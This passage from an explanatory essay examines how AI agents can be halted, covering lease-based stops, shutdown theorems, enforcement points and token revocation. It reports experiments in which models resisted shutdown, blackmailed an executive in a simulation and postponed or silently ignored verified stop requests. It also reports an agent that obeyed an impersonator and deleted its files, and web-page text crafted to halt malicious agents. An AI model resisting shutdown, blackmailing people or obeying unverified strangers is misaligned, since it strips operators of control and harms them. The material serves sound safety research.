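Railways have long separated the signal from the halt on purpose. In 1868, Britain first required railways by law to give passengers a way to communicate with the crew, and as Perez explains, the alarm on a modern train still works partly this way. If a passenger uses it while the train is at a platform, the brakes apply. If she uses it between stations, the train keeps moving, and the driver decides whether to stop there or continue to the next platform, where people can get off safely.

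It makes sense for this stop to depend on the driver's cooperation, because a train full of smoke is more dangerous in a tunnel than at a platform and because some alarms are false. One British operator counted 219 malicious uses of the alarm in 2018, which caused more than 4,100 minutes of delay, an average of nearly 19 minutes each.

The arrangement fails when passengers can't tell that anyone has received their signal. At Holland Park station in London in 2013, an electrical fault filled a carriage with smoke and passengers pulled the alarm. They saw no response and could not open the doors, and about thirteen of them, including children, climbed out onto the track. At Clapham Common in 2023, around 100 of an estimated 500 passengers got themselves out of a train that was partly in a tunnel. Perez observes that in both cases the alarm worked as designed, but nobody told the passengers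 that it had. Yue was in a similar position, and an automatic reply that her message was waiting for the current run to end would have sent her to the Mac mini two minutes sooner, though it would not have stopped the agent.

On 25 February 1983, during the start-up of a reactor at the Salem nuclear plant in New Jersey, the protection system correctly sent an automatic signal to shut the reactor down, but the equipment failed to carry it out. Two circuit breakers supplied the current that held the reactor's control rods above the core. If either had opened, the rods would have fallen and ended the chain reaction, but both stayed closed. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Generic Letter 83-28, issued in July 1983, reports that an operator shut the reactor down manually about 30 seconds after the automatic signal, and it attributes the failure to a sticking part in the breakers. The manual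 control worked because it also operated a second release mechanism, which the automatic signal did not use.

The same reactor had received an automatic trip signal three days earlier. An operator had tripped it by hand at almost the same moment, so the rods fell and the shutdown looked normal. Investigators established only after the second event that the breakers had also failed to respond to the earlier automatic signal. The failure had gone unnoticed because people had checked that the reactor was off without checking which signal had turned it off. A company could make the same mistake if it tests its agent's stop button while an engineer is also closing the program by hand.

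### When silence means stop

Yue's messages, the MCP cancellation and the automatic trip at Salem were all orders to a system that would otherwise carry on. The opposite design lets a system run only while permission keeps arriving. Computer engineers call the permission a lease and the regular message that renews it a heartbeat. For an AI agent it would work like this:

1. A controller, which is a program under the operator's command, issues a permission that expires after a set time.
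2. Before each action, an enforcement point checks that the permission is still valid.
3. While nobody objects, the controller keeps renewing it.
4. To stop the agent, the operator tells the controller to stop renewing. The permission expires and the enforcement point blocks the next action.

An agent that needs renewals to keep running halts when they stop arriving, whether because the controller crashes, a cable is cut or an attacker blocks the operator's messages. An agent that waits for a stop message keeps running if that message is lost. With renewals, the operator doesn't need a working line to the agent in an emergency, when lines tend to fail.

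Process plants commonly use this principle. Perez notes that in a common configuration, a loss of power or signal drives the plant towards its safe state, and that although this is the industry's dominant practice, the main technical standard does not require it. MCP now also uses the principle for tools that an agent reaches over the web. The server keeps a connection open to send its response. If the agent disconnects, the server MUST treat this as a cancellation, but stopping the work is still only a SHOULD.

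The drawback is false stops. Suppose the controller sends a renewal every second and the network loses one message in a thousand, with each loss independent of the others. The operator can choose how many consecutive renewals may be lost before the agent stops.

| Missed renewals in a row that stop the agent | Longest delay after the operator withdraws permission | False stops |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 second | About 86 a day |
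| 2 | 2 seconds | About one every 12 days |
| 3 | 3 seconds | About one every 32 years |

On these assumptions, two extra seconds of delay remove almost all the false stops. Real networks would have more false stops because losses come in clusters. A ten-second outage would stop the agent under every setting in the table, and one such outage a week would cause about 52 false stops a year. To keep running through the outage, the agent would need a permission that lasts longer than ten seconds, but then it could keep acting for that long after the operator had decided to stop it. A company has to choose the duration by comparing the harm an agent can do in that time with the harm of interrupting it. An agent that moves money would justify a much shorter permission than one that summarises documents.

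Software makers already face this trade-off. The Model Context Protocol (2026) removed, in the same version, the ability to resume a broken response stream, so an agent disconnected by a brief network fault can't pick up the response where it broke off. OpenClaw applies a similar rule to its own agents and can abort a run that shows no progress for too long. Some models take a long time to send anything, so its developers had to add an exception to keep the program from reporting them as stalled too early. The Model Context Protocol lets an agent restart its time limit whenever a tool reports progress, but it also recommends an absolute maximum, since a faulty tool could otherwise report progress forever.

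A false stop may also do harm, for instance by interrupting a transfer after the money has left one account but before it has reached the other. And a saboteur can shut the agent down just by blocking the renewals.

Railways found a middle course for emergencies on the line. Under the Metropolitan Railway's 1898 rule book, if a train stopped where the fixed signals might not protect it, the guard had to walk back at least three-quarters of a mile, unless he reached a signal box first, and fix detonators to the rail at set distances. These small charges exploded under the wheels of a following train. Its driver had to stop and then proceed cautiously, and if he saw no further signal after the explosion, he had to treat its absence as a danger signal.

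Under this rule, drivers treated silence as a sign of danger only after a detonator's explosion had put them on alert. They did not stop for silence otherwise, so the rule caused few needless halts. But if the guard was injured or too slow, no detonator exploded, and the driver behind had no warning of this kind. A system that always stops on silence does not depend on a first warning, but it causes more false stops. An AI agent could follow a rule like the detonator's, running normally until a monitor raises an alarm and then acting only with fresh permission for each step. This would suit agents whose harm builds up slowly, provided the monitor catches the problem.

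Stop-on-silence also doesn't determine what carries out the stop. If the agent's own program checks the permission, the stop is still cooperative, and a fault in that program can defeat the check. A purely mechanical version can fail too. The part that stuck at Salem was an undervoltage device, built to open the breaker whenever it lost voltage. It lost voltage as intended, but the latch did not move.

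### How far has a stop got?

Someone who orders a halt needs to know which stage the order has reached, and each stage requires separate evidence. A tick beside a chat message may show that the message was delivered, but a delivered message can wait in OpenClaw's orchestrator for minutes. Acceptance comes later, when a program recognises the order as a stop and begins to act on it.

A system can also accept a stop order it should have rejected. GitLab's *GHSA-8m9v-xpgf-g99m* (2026), a security notice of 2 March, reported that people without authority over an OpenClaw agent could trigger its stop phrases, because the program did not check who had sent them. The notice appeared within days of the release that lengthened the list of phrases. Making an agent easier for its owner to stop can also make it easier for strangers to stop, unless the developers add a check on the sender.

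According to All Things How, a technology help site, typing "/stop" in a chat ends one session of an OpenClaw agent, while a separate command stops the Gateway, the background program that runs the sessions. Users can check that the Gateway has stopped by sending it a test connection. A stopped Gateway refuses the connection. If something still answers, another program is listening in its place, possibly a second copy of the Gateway. This test is better evidence than a message that reads "stopped", but it covers only one program on one computer.

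Even a confirmed halt may not last. The notes for a later OpenClaw release, *v2026.9.2* (2026), list as an improvement that eligible interrupted tasks now resume after a restart. This helps after a power cut, but a user who killed an agent in the middle of a destructive task should check that the task is gone before restarting the program.

| State of the order | What it proves | What it does not prove | Example |
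|---|---|---|---|
| Sent | A person or program issued the order | That anything received it | Yue's "STOP OPENCLAW" leaves her phone |
| Received | The order reached a program or person at the other end | That the receiver recognised it as a stop, or will act on it soon | The message waits in the orchestrator's queue |
| Accepted | The receiver recognised the order and undertook to act | That the sender had the right to give it, or that the work has ended | A tool's server registers a cancellation while the tool is still running |
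| Enforced | One identified part of the system can no longer act | That other processes or outside services have stopped, or that the part will stay off | The operating system ends the orchestrator |
| Confirmed | An independent check found that part inactive at that moment | That it will not restart, or that anyone has repaired the earlier harm | The Gateway refuses a test connection |

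## Does an AI system obey a signal to stop?

Even if the model had received Yue's messages at once, it could have kept deleting. Models released in 2026 obey most clear requests to stop, but in a test published in October, none of seven leading models obeyed every time. Some of the most obedient models also obeyed orders to stop that nobody with authority had given.

### How an agent can learn to avoid interruption

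One early worry concerned reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward for each, and gradually comes to favour the actions that lead to the highest total. In 2016, Orseau and Armstrong's *Safely Interruptible Agents* showed how stopping such an agent can change what it learns. In their example, a robot earns 0.6 for sorting boxes inside a warehouse and 1 for carrying in a box from outside. On half its trips outside it rains, so a person shuts it down and carries it in, and it earns nothing. The average reward for a trip outside is then 0.5, less than the 0.6 for sorting, so the robot learns to stay indoors even though its owner still wants the boxes brought in. By the same process, an agent might learn to disable its own off switch if it could reach it, or to provoke interruptions if they led to reward.

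Whether this happens depends on a detail of the learning rule. Two standard rules, Q-learning and Sarsa, keep a running estimate of the total future reward from taking each action in each situation. After every step, both move the estimate towards a target:

reward just received + γ × value of the next situation

Here γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Q-learning values the next situation by the best action available there, whether or not the agent takes it. Sarsa values that situation by the action the agent takes there, even if an operator forced that action.

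Orseau and Armstrong give an example with γ set at 0.5. The agent can stay where it is and earn 0.9 a step, or move to a second place and earn 1. There it would normally earn 1 again, but an interruption forces it to take an action that earns nothing. Without interruptions, earning 1 at every step is worth 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2, while staying put is worth 1.8. If an operator interrupts half the time, moving is worth at most 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.75. Sarsa learns this lower value, so the agent stays where nobody interrupts it. Q-learning leaves the forced action out of its target, so its estimate for moving still approaches 2 and the agent keeps moving to where it can be interrupted. A small change to Sarsa fixes the problem by updating its estimate after an interruption with an action the agent would have chosen itself.

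Orseau and Armstrong call an agent safely interruptible if it eventually acts as though nobody will ever interrupt it again. They prove that even an idealised agent that can learn any predictable environment a computer could simulate can have this property. But their proofs require the agent to keep trying every action, so the chance that pressing the stop button takes effect must start below 1 and rise towards it. Some early presses would therefore do nothing, which is a drawback in an emergency stop. They also leave open whether every learning method, including policy search, can be modified to be safely interruptible. The reinforcement learning that developers commonly use on language models is a form of policy search.

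### Thornley's shutdown theorems

A safely interruptible agent behaves as if no interruption is coming. The philosopher Elliott Thornley (2024) considered a different agent, which knows about its shutdown button and can influence whether it is pressed. As Thorstad explains the model, the agent can leave the button alone, make a press less likely, or make one more likely. Suppose that the agent values continuing to run at 10 and shutdown at 0. The chance of a press is 50% if it leaves the button alone, 10% if it tries to prevent a press, and 90% if it tries to press the button itself. The expected values of these options are 5, 9 and 1, so the agent tries to prevent a press. If it preferred to be off, it would try to press the button.

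Thornley's first theorem reaches this result without assuming that the agent assigns numbers to outcomes. It rests on six assumptions:

- The agent's ranking of two options doesn't depend on what else is available.
- If it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C.
- It prefers a higher chance of a better outcome.
- It doesn't mind exchanging one outcome for another that it likes equally well.
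- It plans by predicting its own later choices and working backwards.
- It doesn't care whether it has interfered with the button, only about what happens afterwards.

According to Perez, Thornley's three theorems show that such agents often try to prevent or cause a press of the shutdown button, even when doing so leaves them somewhat worse off. Perez says the theorems also show that patience and the ability to discriminate between options, which make an agent useful, can strengthen the incentive to do this.

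The last of the six assumptions is the most doubtful. Thorstad compares the agent to his dog, which would rather eat something it has found on a walk but drops it when told to. Thornley's theorem describes what the agent prefers before anyone asks it to stop. A request to stop can give it evidence that carrying on would be harmful, as in the off-switch game. And an agent that cares about what people want will not be indifferent between obeying a request and blocking it. Thornley replies that an aversion to interfering with the button would be hard to train. Thorstad thinks this difficulty matters for catastrophic risk only if the agent already cares so little about people that it would ignore an urgent warning.

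Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar (2023) argue that the way agents learn makes them likely to resist shutdown. They assume that an agent's good behaviour in training doesn't determine what it values in new situations, and that every set of values consistent with the training is equally likely. For each set that favours shutting down in a new situation, they can construct others that favour some way of staying on. If there are many ways of staying on, shutdown becomes unlikely. Thorstad objects that trained models do apply what they learned to new cases, so a model that wouldn't steal a garden snake is also unlikely to steal an albino one.

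Both arguments are useful to developers mainly as a list of what training has to instill, above all a settled reluctance to interfere with a stop. They don't predict what a particular model will do, and experiments are needed to find out whether current training instills that reluctance.

### Shutdown in the middle of a task

In *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (2026), Jeremy Schlatter, Benjamin Weinstein-Raun and Jeffrey Ladish tested thirteen models in more than 100,000 trials. In the set-up Thorstad describes, a model worked through a list of mathematics problems and learned partway through that requesting another problem would trigger its shutdown. The researchers counted the model as resisting if it answered later problems, which meant it had kept the shutdown from taking effect.

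OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of trials when they were not instructed to allow it. Perez reports that codex-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro also resisted, and that the highest rate for any model was 97%. An instruction in the user's message to allow the shutdown cut resistance to 0% in GPT-5 and 2% in o3, but only to 72% in Grok 4. When the researchers clarified that the shutdown should go ahead even if it interrupted the task, Grok 4 still resisted in 67% of trials. Its rate fell to 2% only when they stated that the instruction took priority over all others.

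Schlatter and colleagues also found that most models were more likely to resist shutdown when the command to allow it was moved to the system prompt. The system prompt holds the standing instructions a company gives a model, and it normally outranks anything the user types. This is bad news for a company that relies on standing instructions, since it would naturally put the command to allow shutdown there.

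Thorstad accepts that some models resist in some situations, but makes four objections to drawing broader conclusions. First, the task involved no significant harm. Second, the evidence comes from a single task in a single study. Third, once the models had an instruction to allow shutdown, the problem lay largely with Grok 4, so most results for the other twelve models could count as evidence against widespread resistance. Fourth, the instructions may have been unclear. When Google DeepMind's interpretability team told three leading models that they could shut themselves down by continuing to ask for the next problem, resistance disappeared. It also disappeared when the team told the models that a more capable system would replace them.

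The last result is hard to explain as self-protection, because telling the models they would be wiped and replaced should have made them resist more. It fits better with models that prioritized an unfinished task. But the motive makes little difference to the person trying to stop an agent. An operator in a hurry won't try several wordings of an instruction to find one that works, and the effect of the system prompt shows that good wording may not be enough.

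Other experiments put models under far more pressure. Anthropic's researchers placed leading models in a simulated company, threatened them with replacement, and gave them compromising information about the executive responsible. According to Perez, the models blackmailed the executive in 79% to 96% of runs. The experiment shows that models can resort to blackmail in a contrived dilemma, but these rates don't measure how often they do so in ordinary use.

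*The Shadow Self* (2026) looks for misbehaviour in more realistic settings. Its benchmark, IMPRESS, pairs possible motives with risky actions and generates scenarios for each pair. The larger version kept 8,720 of 20,000 candidate scenarios after quality checks. Perez reports a misalignment rate of 15.8% for the motive of resisting shutdown, among the lowest in the benchmark, compared with 26.0% for minimising effort. The shutdown rate is well below the blackmail rates, but still about one scenario in six. It measures risky behaviour in generated scenarios, so it doesn't show how likely an agent is to ignore an ordinary request to stop.

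### Results on current models

Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, including Thornley, measured that chance more directly in *ShutdownMod* (2026). They took saved records of agents at work, cut each one off partway through, inserted a request to stop and recorded what the model did next. They tested seven models on 50 records from each of three collections: SWE-bench Verified (software repairs), Terminal-Bench 2 (command-line tasks) and SWE-chat (real conversations between programmers and coding agents). With six requests and ten cut-off points for each record, they ran 63,000 trials.

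The model could stop, postpone, refuse, or ask for a signature check. A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce, so a valid one shows that the request came from the trusted operator. Biyani and colleagues counted a model as non-compliant if it postponed, refused or carried on with the task. The pooled non-compliance rate across models was 0.8% on SWE-bench, 3.6% on Terminal-Bench and 1.4% on SWE-chat. Neither Anthropic's Fable 5 nor OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol exceeded 0.3% in any collection.

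They also ran a version in which the request to stop arrived as plain text, with no signature and no way to check one. In a third version, they hid the request in files and query results that the agent read during its work. Stopping was the wrong response there, because instructions found in such data carry no authority. The table gives the results on Terminal-Bench.

| Model | Ignored a real request, check available | Ignored a real request, no check | Stopped for a planted request |
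|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |

Without a check, a model can't verify that a request to stop is genuine. Qwen never stopped for a planted request but ignored nearly half of the real ones. Gemini obeyed 96% of the real requests but also stopped for most of the planted ones. DeepSeek did fairly well on both measures, so the trade-off between them isn't strict. The last two columns aren't quite comparable, because every planted request used the same wording, an emergency halt from a human overseer, which models rarely ignored when it was real. Fable 5 benefited most clearly from the check, with its non-compliance falling from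 23% to zero. This suggests that most of its failures came from doubt about the sender rather than attachment to the task.

A check doesn't remove every failure. On SWE-chat, 60.8% of non-compliant responses (roughly 180 of 21,000 total responses) came after the check had confirmed that the request was genuine. In one case, Kimi verified a scheduled shutdown and then postponed it because it had finished a repair but not submitted it. A user might welcome that delay in a software repair but not in a payment run. Some of these failures may be mistakes about procedure, since in 18.5% of the annotated non-compliant responses on SWE-chat, the model agreed to stop but chose the option to postpone.

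The wording of a request to stop can encourage an agent to keep working. In one request, the agent was told that it had used 95% of its text allowance and must stop immediately. Kimi replied, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". This warning produced the most non-compliance in the runs without a check, at 20.6% on SWE-bench and 31.1% on Terminal-Bench. An operator who wants an agent to stop would do better to leave out reasons that sound like a deadline.

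An operator also cannot rely on the agent to announce that it is carrying on. In 77% of the non-compliant responses without a check, the model neither stopped nor registered a refusal or delay. A monitor that looks only for refusals would miss these cases, so monitors have to watch what the agent does next.

Models may behave differently when they recognise a test, so Biyani and colleagues asked two other models to rate how likely each transcript was to come from an evaluation. The benchmark transcripts scored 0.95 and 0.98 out of 1. The SWE-chat transcripts scored 0.79, close to the 0.81 that the same judges gave to transcripts of real use. The SWE-chat results are therefore the least likely to be explained by models behaving well because they recognised a test, though the ratings don't measure what the tested models themselves recognised.

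The low rates do not refute the experiments of Schlatter and colleagues. In *ShutdownMod*, the model could only respond to a request that had already arrived and had no access to the shutdown mechanism. A model that persuaded its operator never to send a request would count as fully compliant. All the tasks involved software, and the models' goals came from their instructions.

Training may also teach a model to resist shutdown. In *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026), researchers trained models on short examples that argued against shutdown, for instance because it would lose unfinished work. The behaviour carried over to 36 new scenarios involving shutdown, replacement and similar events, most strongly when the training examples gave explicit first-person reasons for continuing. The researchers produced this tendency on purpose, so the experiment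 isn't evidence that ordinary training does so, but it shows that a few test results from a model's current version may not hold after its developer trains it further.

### Agents that obey a stranger

A stop that anyone can trigger is itself a weakness. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes a test on the chat service Discord in which someone changed his display name to match that of an agent's owner. The agent treated him as suspicious in the channel where they had already been talking. He then opened a new private channel, where the agent had no record of the earlier conversation. There it accepted him as its owner based on his name and tone, and began responding to his requests, which included a system shutdown. According to Perez, the agent shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges.

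The agent's refusal in the first channel had depended on its memory of the conversation, so the refusal did not carry over to a new channel. *Agents of Chaos* proposes putting the owner's permanent Discord user ID in the agent's instructions, since a stranger can copy a display name but not the ID. That would help on Discord, but the model would still have to compare the IDs itself. A program that checks the ID or a signature before passing on the order would not depend on the model's judgement. Orseau and Armstrong suggested something similar in 2016. Their agent can be interrupted only in the ways its designers specify, such as by a digitally signed message.

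### Can text on a web page stop somebody else's agent?

Agents' readiness to follow text they come across might be useful for defense. A website that an agent is attacking cannot access the agent's orchestrator or credentials, but it controls the pages the agent reads. KILLBENCH, the benchmark in *Can We Stop Malicious AI?*, tests whether text on those pages can make the agent stop.

Its 550 harmful requests cover eight activities, including harassment, misinformation and the collection of personal data. The researchers disguised each request in one of ten ways that people use to get around a model's safeguards. They tried four kinds of agent:

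- an ordinary agent that reads text
- one that also processes images
- one whose system prompt tells it to ignore orders to halt on web pages
- one built on a model whose safety training someone had removed

The stopping text always appeared on the second page the agent visited. A run succeeded if the agent halted as soon as it read the text, before doing anything harmful. The main measure excludes runs in which the model had already refused the task on its own.

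On this measure, text refined by an automated search stopped agents in 47.1% of runs on average, and a handwritten command to halt stopped them in 46.3%. A notice citing computer-crime laws stopped them in 22.6%, and a string of characters optimised against a small model stopped them in 3.7%. The highest single result was 98%, for the refined text against an image-reading agent built on Grok 4.3.

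Results varied greatly between models. Averaged over all four texts, the rate was 46.2% for GPT-5.2 and 8.9% for Google's Gemma 4. GPT-5.2's figure should be read with some caution, because the model also stopped in about 62% of harmful runs with no text on the page. Grok 4.3 gives clearer evidence. Without a command, it completed about 93% of the harmful tasks, but on the ordinary agent the handwritten command stopped 89% of the runs the model hadn't already refused.

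An attacker can weaken this defence by telling agents in advance to ignore such text. The refined version then succeeded in only 16.4% of runs and the handwritten command in 7.7%. After a model's safety training was removed, the legal notice stopped only 0.16% of runs, while the refined text still stopped 39%. The legal notice appears to depend on safety training that teaches a model to respect the law.

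The texts also stopped agents that were doing nothing wrong. The researchers tested this on GPT-5.2 with 250 legitimate tasks.

| Text on the page | Harmful runs halted at once | Legitimate tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | Not applicable | 78.7% |
| Handwritten command | 52.9% | 0.8% |
| Text refined by automated search | 50.0% | 22.0% |
| Legal notice | 31.9% | 1.6% |
| Optimised string | 6.1% | 48.4% |

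Putting the handwritten command on every page of a site would also shut out almost every legitimate agent. *Can We Stop Malicious AI?* suggests limiting the text to pages where harm is concentrated, such as payment pages and bulk downloads. This would block fewer legitimate agents, but the text would be no better at distinguishing harmful agents from harmless ones.

The success rates also apply only if the agent reads the text. If an agent visited a page with the text only 60% of the time, a halt rate of 47% would fall to about 28%. The researchers ran each combination only once, so small differences, such as the one between the two leading texts, mean little. Text on a page may be worth having when a site has no other way to stop an agent, but it is still a cooperative stop, and it is weakest against an attacker who expects it.

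### Building acceptance into the agent

If requests to stop are unreliable, developers could try to build agents that have no reason to resist them. Perez finds that no leading developer's published safety framework treats the ability to interrupt a system as a design commitment or provides for halting a model already in operation. Researchers have proposed several ways to remove an agent's reason to resist, each of which depends on a condition.

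Thornley himself proposes removing the preference that his theorem depends on. The agent may prefer one outcome to another only if both involve running for the same length of time. It therefore has no preference between a short run and a long one, and no reason to give anything up for more time. Carissa Cullen and colleagues (2026), whose work Thorstad describes, trained agents this way in small grid worlds, where the agents collected coins and could press a button to make the game last longer. The training rewarded them for choosing at random between short and long games while collecting as many coins as they could in the time available. The agents learned to do both almost perfectly.

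Such an agent gives up useful time. An ordinary agent presses the button whenever a longer game offers more coins, while Cullen's agents choose the short game about half the time, however many coins the long one contains. Thorstad argues that this loss can grow without limit. The approach therefore makes sense only if resistance to shutdown is likely and harmful enough to justify worse performance. The case for it would be stronger for an agent with access to a power grid than for one that handles routine paperwork.

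Alessio Benavoli, Alessandro Facchini and Marco Zaffalon (2025) start from a different problem, which Perez summarises. If a designer gives an agent a penalty of 1,000 points for ignoring a stop order, the agent still gains by ignoring it for a task worth 1,001 points. A larger penalty only raises that threshold, and no finite penalty can express a rule that disobedience is never permissible. Benavoli and his colleagues propose ranking the stop command above every other objective, much as a dictionary sorts words by their first letter before their second. The agent would first discard every option that disobeys the order, then compare the rest by their value.

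Their condition is that the surrounding equipment can bring everything to a safe state when the agent stops. An agent that obeys absolutely will stop halfway through a transfer if the order comes then, so something else has to complete or reverse it. Absolute priority also makes it more important to check who sent the order, since a forged command would override everything else the agent had to do.

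Vincent Conitzer (2026) proposes making shutdown the agent's main goal. As Perez explains the proposal, a weak agent can't switch itself off, so it pursues a secondary goal, the useful work its developers assign. An agent capable enough to defeat its containment would use that ability to shut itself down, so the system would switch off when it became dangerous. This gives up part of Thornley's requirement that an agent neither prevent nor cause the pressing of its shutdown button. The proposal also depends on developers responding to such a shutdown by immediately ceasing to build stronger AI. Conitzer assumes they would, but a company whose new model kept switching itself off might train the next one without that goal.

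## Where in an AI system can a halt be implemented?

Even when an agent has been trained to accept a stop, the stop works only if the agent cooperates. To halt an agent without its cooperation, an operator has to cut off something it needs: the program that carries out its requests, the model that produces them, its permission to use other services, its network connection or the computer it runs on. Different people usually control these, and Perez warns that a stop at one point may leave the activity running elsewhere.

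### Seven enforcement points

Ending the orchestrator takes seconds and affects only the sessions it was running. Whoever runs the program can end it, and if that is a cloud company, the customer sends the company a command. Microsoft's *Stop a session* documents a command that ends a single session of an agent on Microsoft's servers. A successful command returns an empty reply, so the operator doesn't learn what the session had already started elsewhere. The agent's credentials still work, and any subagents that are separate programs keep running.

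An orchestrator can also stop an agent automatically. ServiceNow, which sells software for managing office work, has a switch that disables an agent if it activates too many times on the same records. The switch is meant to avoid needless charges, according to *Kill Switch in Now Assist AI Agents* (2026). It would stop an agent that keeps processing the same receipt, but probably not one that files a wrong claim for each new receipt.

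The developer or the cloud company hosting the model can refuse the agent's requests at the model service. The orchestrator then receives no new instructions, though it may finish the action in progress. It may also carry on with another company's model if its owner has set one up as a backup. The developer can block one customer's account or withdraw the model from everyone. When Anthropic withdrew two models in June 2026, it had 90 minutes to comply with the government's demand, according to an Axios report that Perez cites. Access was restored in stages, the last on 1 July, nineteen days after the order.

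Revoking an agent's credentials cuts it off from the services that accept them, but it can still change anything that needs no credential, such as files on its own computer. Revocation can take effect within seconds or take more than a day, depending on how each service checks credentials. If the agent uses an employee's login, revoking it also locks the employee out, which is a practical reason to give each agent a separate identity.

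A gateway is a program that an agent's requests pass through on their way to tools, accounts or models. The company that runs it can reject all of one agent's requests, starting with the next one, and still let everyone else's through. However, a gateway can't block requests that don't pass through it, such as those the receipts agent makes in a browser if it can also open the expense system's website there.

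Blocking the computer's network connections closes all of these routes at once, even those the operator doesn't know about. Work on the computer itself continues, so an agent on a machine like Yue's Mac mini could keep deleting local files. Other programs on the machine also lose their connections, and the operator may lose remote access. TechTarget recommends that an agent switch to a locked or limited mode if it loses contact with its kill switch.

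Shutting down a server ends every program on it, regardless of owner, and erases its memory, which investigators might have wanted to examine. Axios also notes that powerful AI systems run across many computers, so there is "no single plug to pull". Cloud software often restarts a failed machine's programs on another machine, so the operator has to turn that feature off first.

The last enforcement point is the chip. Researchers have proposed AI chips that stop working unless someone keeps authorising them.

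| Enforcement point | What it cuts | What keeps running | How fast | Who controls it | What else it disrupts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator | The loop that carries out requests | Separate subagents and jobs already handed over | Seconds | Whoever runs the program | Other sessions in the same program |
| Model service | New output from the model | The action in progress | From the next request | The developer or host | One account, or every customer |
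| Credentials | Access to services that accept them | The agent, and work that needs no credential | Seconds to more than a day | The issuer and the receiving service | Anyone who shares the credential |
| Gateway | Requests that pass through it | Requests by any other route | From the next request | The company that runs the gateway | Little, if the agent has its own identity |
| Network | The computer's connections | Local work, and jobs on other computers | Seconds | The network's operator | Other programs on the computer |
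| Servers | Every program on the machine | Programs on other machines | Seconds to minutes | The machine's owner or cloud provider | Everyone using the machine |
| Chips (proposed) | Calculations on the chip | Chips without the switch | Possibly days | Whoever issues the licences | Everything that uses the chip |

The speeds in the table are measured from the moment someone gives the order, and deciding to give it may take longer than carrying it out. Axios reports that under the procedure OpenAI adopted after the Hugging Face breach, staff who receive an alert must pause the activity unless they identify the alert as a false alarm within 30 minutes. OpenAI says its goal is "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues".

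An employer that controls both the orchestrator and the credentials should normally disable both. Ending the orchestrator program stops the running copy at once, and revoking the credentials prevents another copy from using the same access.

### How long a revoked agent can keep acting

Many online services let programs use an account through OAuth 2.0, a standard for granting access without sharing the password. The program receives an access token, which it sends with each request, and often a refresh token, which it uses only to get new access tokens. Access tokens usually expire quickly, so the program has to renew them regularly.

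Suppose the receipts agent gets an access token at 9:00 that lasts 60 minutes, and an administrator revokes its refresh token at 9:05. The agent can't renew its access, but the token it holds is valid until 10:00. Unless the expense system checks for revocation, the agent can keep filing claims for another 55 minutes. If it files a wrong claim every three minutes, it will file about 18 more. The delay is the full 60 minutes if the administrator acts just after a renewal, and averages 30 minutes if the administrator acts at a random moment.

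The expense system may accept the token because of how the issuer designed it. *OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013) describes two designs. A self-contained token carries all the information the service needs to check it without contacting the issuer. A reference token points to a record that the issuer keeps, so the service has to check with the issuer at every request. Revoking a reference token takes effect at the next request, but the constant checking adds traffic and makes the service dependent on the issuer. With a self-contained token, the service won't be notified of a revocation unless someone sets up another way to do so.

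The OAuth revocation standard allows for this difference. It requires issuers to support revoking refresh tokens, but only recommends that they support revoking access tokens. Under the standard, an issuer accepts a revocation request only from the program that received the token. For an agent, that program is usually the orchestrator, which may be the program that has gone wrong. The issuer can still revoke tokens without a request.

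A success code in reply to the command also doesn't prove that the token was revoked, because the issuer sends the same code when it receives an invalid token. An administrator who pastes in a damaged copy of the token may therefore get a success message while the real token still works.

*Global Token Revocation* (Parecki, 2026) proposes letting a security tool or an outside identity provider ask an issuer to revoke all of a user's tokens at once. This would help when the agent's own program can't be trusted to send the request. It is a blunt measure, because the user has to log in again before getting new tokens. The proposal was still a draft in February 2026.

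Continuous access evaluation (CAE) lets a service reject an access token before it expires. Insinuator's *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID* (2026) explains that the issuer and the services notify each other of security changes directly, so services don't have to keep asking about each token. In Microsoft's description, when an administrator revokes a user's sessions, Entra, Microsoft's identity system, sends an event to services such as Exchange. The service can then reject the user's token the next time the user's program presents it. Microsoft aims for a response in near real time but warns of delays of up to 15 minutes.

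Microsoft also extends the tokens' lifetime from a default of one hour to as much as 28 hours, since it no longer relies on expiry to end access. It had tried shorter lifetimes and found they made its services less reliable without removing the risk. Longer lifetimes are reasonable where a service acts on the events, but much more dangerous where it doesn't. The table shows the most the receipts agent could do under different arrangements.

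| How the service treats the token | Longest time the agent can keep acting | Wrong claims in that time |
|---|---|---|
| Asks the issuer at every request | Until the next request | None |
| Accepts it for 5 minutes without checking | 5 minutes | 1 or 2 |
| Acts on a revocation event that takes 15 minutes to arrive | 15 minutes | About 5 |
| Accepts it for 60 minutes without checking | 60 minutes | About 20 |
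| Accepts it for 28 hours and ignores revocation events | 28 hours | About 560 |

The last row is a worst case, but the standards behind CAE do allow a service to ignore an event. IETF's *Security Event Token (SET)* defines the event format and states that "security events are not commands issued between parties". Events report facts, such as the revocation of a token. *OpenID Continuous Access Evaluation Profile 1.0* (Cappalli and Tulshibagwale, 2025) defines an event reporting that a session has ended, which receivers can use to reduce access.

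*CAEP Interoperability Profile 1.0* (Tulshibagwale, Deshpande and Schreiber, 2026), a draft of rules for making such systems work together, requires receivers to be able to accept events but doesn't specify what to do with a session after learning that it has been revoked. Unless it chooses otherwise, a receiver collects events by asking for them, so it learns of a revocation only when it next asks.

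OAuth revocation is a command to the issuer, while a CAE event only informs the service that receives it. That service is the enforcement point because it decides whether to block the agent.

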